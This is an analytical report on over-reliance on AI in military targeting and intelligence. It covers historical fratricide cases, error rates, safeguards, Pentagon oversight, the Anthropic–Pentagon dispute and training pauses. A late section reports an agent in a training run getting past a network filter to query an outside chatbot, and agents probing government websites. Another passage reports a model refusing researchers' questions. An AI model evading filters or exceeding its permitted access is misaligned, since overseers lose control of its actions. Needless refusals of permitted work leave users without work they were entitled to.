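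On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software classified it as a missile designed to destroy radars. The battery did not recognise any reply from the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The rules for recognising this kind of missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic.

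On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system generated a false ballistic missile track. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not yet intend to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Patriot is the standard example of excessive trust in a military system, and the description fits. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had been taught that trust and had little information to check the classification against, so telling them to be more sceptical would not have supplied the missing air picture.

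### USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving to attack. Data recorded by the Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Navy found that an operator had reported a military transponder code, possibly because his equipment had picked up another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilians shared with the Iranian military. Other crew members then reported that the airliner was descending. The investigators thought stress had led these crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

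Kahn and colleagues use this case to show that people can override a correct system. That is true of the crew as a whole, but the captain heard false reports from people whose consoles had the right data; he did not see a correct identification and reject it. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, and the investigation led to a recommendation to add it. At Minab, too, correct information existed but did not reach the people who made the decision.

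The four cases involve different combinations of causes:

| Case | Data error | Model or software error | Failure to check | Command pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | None reported | Chatbot misidentified the cargo | Report circulated before the check that found the error | General pressure for speed reported; its role here is unknown |
| Minab, 2026 | Outdated record; analyst's note missing from the target database | None shown | Commanders approved flagged targets; vetting unclear | Rush to supply targets for the start of the war |
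| Patriot, 2003 | No recognised friendly reply from the Tornado | Aircraft classified as a missile; false missile track | Crews relied on the software; Tornado's crew lacked a wider air picture | Little time; procedures favoured automatic operation |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Military code wrongly linked to the airliner | No error found in the altitude data | False reports not compared with the displays | Minutes to decide during a gun battle |

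Every row includes a failure to check, but this pattern partly reflects hindsight. Once investigators know what went wrong, they can nearly always name a check that would have caught it, but it is harder to tell how many other targets the same staff should have checked just as carefully. The ship is the only one of the four cases with reported evidence that a language model made an error.

### Why incidents cannot give an error rate

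The rate of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Kahn and colleagues could estimate it for the cadets, but the ship case provides only one wrong output, which people accepted for a while. Nobody outside the military knows how many other wrong outputs there were, or how many analysts caught at their desks.

Dividing the one incident by all chatbot uses would not give a meaningful error rate for intelligence work. TechRadar reports that Pentagon staff sent tens of millions of prompts through GenAI.mil in five months, but most of the known uses of that portal are routine, such as writing memos and making slides. The error in the ship case came from intelligence work, and the chatbot involved may have been a different tool.

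As with Lavender's error rate, the apparent risk depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board reported that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting in 2003, and that Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but also to 18 per cent of the 11 targets in these counts (nine missiles and two aircraft). The first figure describes the risk to a pilot on an average flight, although many flights never came near a Patriot. The second is closer to what a battery commander needs when deciding whether to trust an engagement.

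Near misses are especially likely to stay hidden. The ship case was discovered because the error caused visible action, with aircraft in the air and armed people waiting to board. If a chatbot had instead described real nuclear components as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off and nobody would have had a reason to reread the manifest. Similarly, if a model wrongly described an empty building as a weapons store, staff might record a strike on it as a success.

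Correct outputs go uncounted for a different reason. An accurate summary that helps an analyst finish early is not newsworthy. Without a count of such cases, nobody can tell whether the chatbot reduced analysts' mistakes. The most dramatic successes do become public, but often through commanders or suppliers who want to promote the tools.

Secrecy hides both kinds of case. Officials who disclose a classified error risk their careers and possibly prosecution, and CNN published the ship story months after the event. One public case could therefore reflect very different totals. If there were 20 similar incidents and each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of exactly one becoming public would be 38 per cent. With 100 incidents and a 1 per cent chance for each, it would be 37 per cent.

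An increase in reported incidents would be equally hard to interpret. It could mean that staff were accepting more errors, that more of them were using the tools, or that reporters had found more people willing to talk. People trying to avoid blame can also distort the record. A commander may prefer to attribute a bad strike to software failure, and the software's supplier has an interest in attributing it to human error.

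With access to the classified records, the inspectors general could produce better evidence by taking a random sample of AI-assisted intelligence reports, including those that caused no trouble, and comparing each with its sources. If they checked 300 and found no serious error, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all such reports contained one. To measure over-reliance, they would also need the original chatbot outputs, including wrong ones that analysts corrected before anyone else saw them.

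## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance

Comparing old reports with their sources would show how many wrong outputs got through, but staff also need safeguards that catch errors in time. Experiments suggest that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Nobody appears to have published a test of labels, planted errors or logs on military staff who use language models, though these safeguards sound sensible.

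### Deciding before seeing the output

An analyst can write down her own answer, and how sure she is of it, before the software shows her the model's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think when they might otherwise just agree. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in software, cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but does not give the size of the effect. The West Point study cannot be used to estimate it either, because every cadet answered before seeing any advice.

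The method suits questions with a short answer and little evidence to read, such as whether a vehicle in an image is a missile launcher. It works less well for a summary of 60 reports, because reading them all first would take up the time the model was meant to save. The analyst could instead read six at random and write a provisional answer, which might stop her from accepting a summary that contradicts all six. But if only one of the 60 reports mentions a family in the building, she has a 10 per cent chance of picking it.

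An analyst who must enter her own answer before seeing the model's may, in a hurry, type a guess such as "probably withdrawing" just to reach the next screen. She may also stick to a wrong first answer when the model is right. A headquarters could detect both problems by saving the first and final answers and comparing them with what turned out to be true.

### Links from each claim to its source

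A link beside each claim makes checking easier, but it can also make a wrong claim more convincing. Liu and Gao cite one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the task. A maze, for example, may take minutes to solve, but following a line someone else has drawn takes seconds, and a line that crosses a wall is obviously wrong.

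Links to sources should help most if the software attaches them to small factual claims and leaves the analyst to draw conclusions from them. An analyst can quickly check "Two lorries entered the yard at 21:40" against a linked image, but checking "The brigade is withdrawing" against 14 linked reports takes almost as much work as writing it. At ten seconds per claim, checking an assessment with 20 claims takes a little over three minutes. At five minutes per claim, it takes 100 minutes, and the analyst will probably check only a few.

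A supporting passage can still mislead, as the false-reliance study of physicians suggests. The link should also lead to the original intercept or image rather than to another summary, which may contain the same mistake.

An analyst can't use citation links to find reports that the model left out, so the software could list the titles of all the reports it retrieved but did not cite for her to skim. She would still miss any report that the search failed to find.

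### Labels that survive copying

The false report on the Chinese ship's cargo became harder to question after AI put it into a standard format. A label might have warned readers, but only if it stayed with the claim. A label stored in a file's metadata often disappears when someone copies a sentence into a new document.

American defense staff already mark text by classification and have to carry the marks over when they reuse classified material. For example, nearly every paragraph of a May evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, begins with "(U)", for unclassified. AI-generated text could be marked in the same way, with a record number for tracing it back to the prompt, the output and the sources.

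The label should describe what the model did. "AI translated the slang; no linguist has checked it" gives a reader a reason to return to the phone call, whereas "AI-assisted" might refer to a spelling correction. If an office requires staff to run every product through AI, "AI-assisted" will appear on everything and readers will stop noticing it. Even when rare, that label might have little effect, since the cadets followed an "algorithm" and a human analyst about equally often.

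Words for confidence can also change meaning as a report passes from one person to another. If an analyst writes "likely" to mean 60 per cent and a targeting officer reads it as 90 per cent, an accurate caveat will still mislead the officer. A 2022 Pentagon plan directed the Joint Staff to standardise these terms across intelligence and operations. The Defense Department's Inspector General found that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed this.

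### Checks from a different source

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, and Liu and Gao show one way this can happen with language models. They gave models pairs of software functions, one with a security flaw and one where a programmer had fixed it, along with notes from a program that analyses software. Some notes were true, but others were fabricated, with a false report that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

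Across 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models often responded to an alarm by looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it, but they tended to accept an assurance without looking.

Liu and Gao then tried to make the models more careful. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify seemed to produce an 18-point gain, but it did not replicate on new data. A more reliable method was to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

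The experiment tested models on code, so its numbers do not apply to people reading intelligence. The pattern is still worth testing there, because a reviewer who reads the assurance "no civilians at this site" may have no obvious reason to look further. A staff that uses a second model should give it one claim at a time with the original material, but not the first model's draft.

To check that claim about civilians, the reviewer would also need evidence from outside the file, such as new images. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir changed its system after the Minab strike so that it would re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This should help if it leads to a new photograph or a search of other databases, but not if the system only rereads the same outdated record, which would still list the site as a military base.

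The Pentagon's 2022 plan called for red teams, independent groups of people who look for other explanations, to help keep staff from misidentifying targets. The Army reopened its red-team school and held the first course in autumn 2023. It later stopped paying for the instructors, according to the DoD Inspector General.

### Limits on which tools may feed which decisions

A headquarters could let staff use a chatbot to find documents but forbid them from basing a boarding or a strike solely on its text. The chatbot would make just as many mistakes, but each would do less harm. The rule should still allow useful checks. Steve Feldstein told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence, detect changes in imagery and decide which incoming drones to deal with first, Military Times reported.

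These rules are hard to enforce, as the dispute over how carefully officers checked Lavender's suggestions shows. A list of approved tools can also miss the path that information takes, as with the line "three helicopters serviceable", so the rule has to cover facts as well as tools. It could require staff to confirm every fact behind a strike or a flight in the original record, and to reject records older than a set limit.

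Suppliers used to impose some limits through their terms of use. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the Pentagon's January strategy, responsible AI should use models without usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. If suppliers accept that, the military will have to set almost all the limits itself.

### Training

The West Point results give some evidence that training helps, but the trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that training alone is not enough, and neither study shows which kind works best. At the hearing, Joseph Chapa called for specialised courses for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. That seems better than a general introduction to chatbots, since people with a little knowledge of AI switched their answers more often than complete beginners.

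The DoD Inspector General found that the US Joint Special Operations Command had developed its own course on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployments. Other commands still needed clear, standardised training. Most of them had not carried out strikes recently, so their staff had less experience. The Joint Staff replied that it already shares material on cognitive bias.

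Nobody has published results showing that graduates of the special-operations course catch more errors. The analyst behind the ship report worked for US Special Operations Command, the course's parent organisation, but there is no public record of whether the analyst had taken the course. The military could test the course by giving graduates and untrained colleagues the same target file with a mistake in it. Trainees might learn more from approving a bad summary and then reading the original reports than from a lecture on automation bias.

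### Planted errors and logs

A supervisor can measure how well reviewers check outputs by adding known mistakes to some of them and counting how many of those mistakes the reviewers find. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags.

Suppose a supervisor plants 50 errors in a model's outputs and the reviewers find 30 of them, or 60 per cent. They also find 12 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the outputs contained about 20 real errors (12 ÷ 0.6), and the reviewers missed eight. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46 to 72 per cent, so the reviewers may have missed between about five and 14 real errors.

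The estimate of how many errors staff catch will be too high if the planted errors are obvious, such as a village in the wrong country. Some should be omissions, which are harder to notice. Staff may also be unusually careful when they suspect a test. Above all, the supervisor has to remove every planted error before anyone can act on it, so it is safer to start with exercises and copies of old reports than with live operations.

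Logs could show how people checked outputs that nobody had altered. A useful log would record the prompt, the model's answer, which sources the reviewer opened, what she changed and who approved the result. If an officer approved 40 files without opening a source, a supervisor could ask why. However, a reviewer may open a source without reading it, and staff who know what the software records may click on every link.

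Investigators cannot tell from a log whether a strike hit the right people unless they compare it with the outcome, as they would in the reviews of operations that Feldstein proposes. The Army had been developing a platform to collect reports of civilian harm, which would have been one source of information about outcomes. The Pentagon expected to start using it in October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander overseeing the Iran war said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026).

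### When approval amounts to control

Anna Mysyshyn argued at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval of a strike means little without time, information and the authority to refuse. The hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, was held on 16 September 2026 and examined the promise officials often make in response to concerns about military AI, that a person approves every strike. Mysyshyn also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could notice a bad recommendation and stop it before it did harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a shorter targeting cycle makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement, Military Times reported.

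The commission opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Iraq in 2004. His patrol met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could refuse to shoot because he was in command, and he had seen the man's panic, which a report of gunfire would have left out. An officer who approves a target file has only the information others put in it, unless she can ask for more.

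Supporters of these tools, including Central Command's spokesman, reply that faster analysis can give people more time to think. Chapa thought better education would help. Summers does not think Western forces can keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He sees that as a reason to redesign it, and he wants armies to use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight too.

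Faster analysis may leave more time for judgement, depending on how many targets the commander then asks for. Suppose an officer on an eight-hour shift spends 50 minutes gathering information on each target and ten minutes judging it, and software then cuts the gathering to five minutes.

| Illustration | Before the software | Same number of targets | Four times as many | Eight times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
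| Targets per shift | 8 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| Minutes gathering information on each | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Minutes left to judge each | 10 | 55 | 10 | 2.5 |

On these figures, the officer has more time for each judgement if the number of targets rises less than fourfold. Both sides could therefore be right, but about different headquarters. American officials have mostly described the gain as more targets, which is a reason to side with Mysyshyn until they publish how long approvals take.

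How often an approving officer refuses files can also help show whether the officer is missing flaws. If 5 per cent of the files that reach the officer contain a serious flaw, the chance that 100 in a row are all sound is about 0.6 per cent. An officer who approves all 100 has therefore almost certainly missed a serious flaw, unless earlier reviewers have made such flaws much rarer than 5 per cent.

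Time, information and authority may still not be enough. According to CNN's sources, commanders approved flagged targets before the Minab strike, even though they had a warning and the power to refuse. An approval step works only if the person in charge also has a reason to take warnings seriously, such as knowing that a superior will later ask why she ignored one.

### The rules on weapons and automation bias

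The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It regulates how armed forces design, test and use these weapons, mainly to prevent unintended attacks.

A written assessment does not select or attack targets. If an officer reads a model's false account of a warehouse and orders a missile strike on the building, the missile hits the target the officer chose. The weapon can fully comply with the directive even though nobody checked the account.

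The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, addresses over-reliance more directly. Under its provision G, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should help them understand what the systems can and cannot do, and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". This applies to analysts who use chatbots as well as to missile operators.

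But the declaration is not legally binding, and each state can decide how much training is enough. A United Nations expert group's draft text of May 2025 also proposes that states "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The group deals with lethal autonomous weapons, so its text has much the same gap as Directive 3000.09.

### Who enforces the Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI covers decision-support systems. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, including testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's 14 October 2026 review, pointed out that this is a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

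Auditors at the Government Accountability Office asked officials about ten AI projects, some still at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and six had identified risks in operational use. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in service. The auditors selected these ten projects, and the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to the office, so the answers cannot be used to estimate rates for the whole department.

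The understaffed responsible-AI office is supposed to help such teams. It issued the Pentagon's policy on generative AI and leads its adversarial testing of the most advanced models, according to a National Cryptologic Foundation biography of the office's chief. A working council where parts of the Pentagon could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told the auditors they had problems during that time that more collaboration might have eased, Military Times reported.

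The Pentagon agreed with both of the auditors' recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage (ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*), but officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. The department's record on an earlier recommendation, to identify its AI workforce, is also discouraging. In 2024 it planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and a year later it had given GAO no further information.

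The rules on civilian harm have more legal force. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The department's 2022 plan for this work had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four.

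That month, senior officials proposed closing the centre or cutting it back sharply. The defence secretary had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but staff had left. As of September 2025, the senior steering committee had not met since December 2024. The department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by its deadline. The inspector general concluded that the department might not comply with its own legally required policy. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

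These findings concern civilian harm from any cause, and the inspector general did not attribute any of it to AI. They are relevant because the same people and tools would have to determine whether a model's error contributed to a death. The inspector general's two recommendations were still unresolved when the evaluation came out in May. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept the evaluation was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

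Congress could turn some of this guidance into law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges it to do so in the 2027 defence bill. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, write that senators have begun to propose restrictions but that important gaps in civilian protection remain.

Klasing suggested a smaller change at the September hearing. The Pentagon must already report to Congress each year on civilian casualties, and she wants it to add whether AI was involved. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little, because almost every operation may soon involve some AI. Naming the system, its task and the person who checked its output would be more useful, but the Pentagon could do that only if it had kept the logs.

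## What a training pause or loss of access would change

Labels, planted errors and logs are useful only while staff have a model to check. A developer or a government could stop improving that model, restrict its use or take it away. These actions would have very different effects on a headquarters, though people often call any of them a pause. The best evidence comes from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, when officials ordered Claude off military networks the day before a war began.

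### Five kinds of halt

- No new frontier training: developers stop building models more capable than today's, but can still adjust the ones they have.
- No further training of existing models: the weights of current models stay as they are, so developers cannot retrain them to fix a flaw or suit a military task.
- No inference with tools: a model can answer a prompt, but agents cannot query databases or run other software.
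- A developer's limits on use: contract terms forbid some uses of a model that otherwise keeps running.
- A government ban on a vendor: staff have to remove that company's models, whatever their condition.

The table considers each halt separately. D marks a cell that court findings, official statements or press reports support directly, and I marks an inference from how the software works.

| Halt | Models running on classified networks | New data through retrieval | Fixes | Versions trained on military data | Narrow systems |
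|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new frontier training | Keep running (D) | Continues (I) | Developers can retrain current models (I) | Can go ahead with current models (I) | Unaffected (I) |
| No further training of existing models | Keep running (D) | Continues (I) | Staff can change prompts and filters, but flaws in the weights remain (I) | Stop (I) | Unaffected, unless the halt also covers detectors (I) |
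| No inference with tools | Answer prompts, but agents stop (I) | Stops if retrieval counts as a tool; staff can still paste in text (I) | Developers can retrain models but not fully test agents (I) | Training can go ahead (I) | Keep running, but language models cannot query them (I) |
| Developer's limits on use | Keep running (D) | Continues for permitted uses (I) | Continue (D) | Depend on the contract (I) | Unaffected (I) |
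| Government ban on a vendor | Staff remove them, which took the Pentagon about seven months (D) | Staff must connect documents to a replacement (I) | End when the vendor leaves (I) | Other vendors only, in a reported plan (D) | Keep running, but contractors may have to rework some products (D) |

Nobody has yet imposed a general training pause on a military's suppliers. The table cells on running models rely on evidence about Claude from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August. She found that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. To update Claude, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it.

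A training pause would therefore not change Claude on a classified network. Other suppliers' arrangements may differ, especially if a supplier runs the model on its own computers and military staff only send it prompts.

A model that is no longer updated can still use this morning's intercepts, because retrieval adds them to the prompt. Staff could also add a glossary entry explaining that a smuggler's "long ones" are sometimes drainpipes. But if the model regularly leaves out words like "possibly" when it summarises, new documents won't fix that. Staff would have to put a warning in every prompt, add a check or stop using the model for summaries.

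The halt on inference with tools is the hardest to define. A search that fetches reports and a program that sends a strike request up the chain of command are both tools. A ban on both would take away the sources analysts need to check an answer, while still letting them ask the model to answer from memory. If the purpose is safety, a better rule would allow read-only searches and stop agents from changing records or sending messages.

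### Models trained on classified data

The Pentagon wants to train OpenAI's and xAI's models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico, which cited an MIT Technology Review article based on unnamed sources. The training would take place in a secure data centre, and company employees would see the data only in exceptional cases and with specific authorisation. The Pentagon would first run a trial on unclassified data, such as satellite images.

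A model trained this way might interpret military abbreviations or damaged equipment better than a general one. Experts worried mainly that it would reveal secrets to the wrong people inside the government. For example, a logistics clerk might ask about fuel deliveries and get the name of an informant at the port. A retrieval system can check a user's clearance before it puts a report in the prompt, but training spreads the report's contents across the model's weights, so software has no separate document to withhold. The experts thought a leak to the internet or to the companies was unlikely because the systems have no internet connection.

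A halt on further training would harm these versions before any other military project. If testers found the informant's name after the halt began, the developer could not remove it through training. The staff could try to filter the name from answers, but it would be safer to return to the general model and supply classified reports through retrieval.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

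In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to.

Anthropic argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. It also thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic based these limits on its knowledge of how the models behave. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

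At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

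In a memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also alleged that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation and had asked for a role in approving military decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The order does not name the operation, but it may be the raid on Maduro. Before the government acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

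Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes a more general version of the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of essential technology. This is a fair objection to a rule requiring a commander to phone a company during a battle. But the limits on Claude existed only in the contract. A commander who went ahead without phoning might have breached it, but Anthropic could not have switched Claude off.

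Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Judge Lin found that only two restrictions remained in dispute, so Michael may have meant ones that the company had since agreed to drop.

### From the order to the removal

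Hegseth signed the formal decision designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026, but many reports date the designation to 27 February, when he announced it. That afternoon, about an hour before Hegseth's announcement, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the products.

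The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. The model continued to work despite the bitter dispute between Anthropic and the government.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 27 February | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 6 | Memorandum allows 180 days for removal |
| 8 June | 101 | Press reports that the Pentagon is testing replacements |
| 27 August | 181 | Six months end |
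| 1 September | 186 | The memorandum's 180 days end |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael puts the migration at about 90 per cent |
| 5 October | 220 | Pentagon tells the BBC that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (June 2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI as the companies whose models the Pentagon was testing on classified systems. Michael said in September that Maven had moved "months ago", which probably means spring or early summer. Vincent reported that Michael expected the rest to finish by the end of that month.

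Michael's figure of 90 per cent is hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting users, prompts, software connections, contracts or systems. If he was counting systems, one with a single user would count as much as one with thousands. He is also a senior official of the department that Anthropic was suing and wrote the memorandum at the centre of the case, so he had reason to present the migration as easy.

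Other accounts conflict with his, and the public evidence does not show which is right. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. The BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites sources who described Claude as embedded in Maven. The sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have been describing an earlier arrangement. Maven's main workflows may also have moved while some users kept access to Claude.

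The Pentagon repeated to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael was less categorical in November when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities", for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer did not rule out other uses, such as finding security flaws with Anthropic's Mythos model, which he had called a separate matter in May.

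Civilian agencies moved much faster. The personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies were mostly switching off a tool that staff opened when they wanted it, whereas other software at the Pentagon depended on Claude. CBS News reported that an internal memorandum hinted at uses connected with nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

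A quick ban can stop work altogether. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, told its teams to pause projects it funded that used Anthropic's models. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that contractors did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. Those products could include narrow systems such as radar. If an engineer had used Claude to write part of a radar program, the radar would keep working, but her company might have to rewrite the code to keep its contract.

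### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as an adversary. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot inspect.

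The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, two to one. The majority held that the other law, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", does not require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

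The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It accepted the Pentagon's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The concern is still reasonable, because training can make a model refuse a request its developer would have allowed. But any company's model might do this, so the concern is a better reason to test every model on military prompts than to ban one supplier.

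Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request. For now the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its systems and contracts, while Judge Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

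### OpenAI's September pause

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

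There appears to be no public evidence that the pause interrupted a military service. Vincent reported that the Pentagon had added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil less than a month earlier, with chat, files, projects and customised versions of the chatbot. A halt on tool use would not cover plain chat answers, but it might cover reading an uploaded file if tool use were defined broadly. The pause would also affect the military version only if it ran on one of the "most capable" models, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have said whether it did.

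The BBC reported on 5 October that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. A long interruption to those tools might have come up in the BBC's interviews, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the reporters were asking about Anthropic. A commander who depends on such a tool would want the contract to specify whether a developer's safety pause applies to military copies and how much warning staff would get.

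### The cost in military advantage

During a training pause, a force would keep the models it already has but miss out on future improvements. Michael argues that falling behind matters because the leading model changes every month, or even every week. But nobody appears to have published a test showing that staff make better military judgements with the newest model than with the one before it.

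The loss from a training pause would also be delayed. If a force takes seven months to test and install each model, then for the first seven months of a pause it would still receive models that developers had finished before the pause began. After that, it would fall behind any rival that had kept training, and the gap would grow to the full length of the pause.

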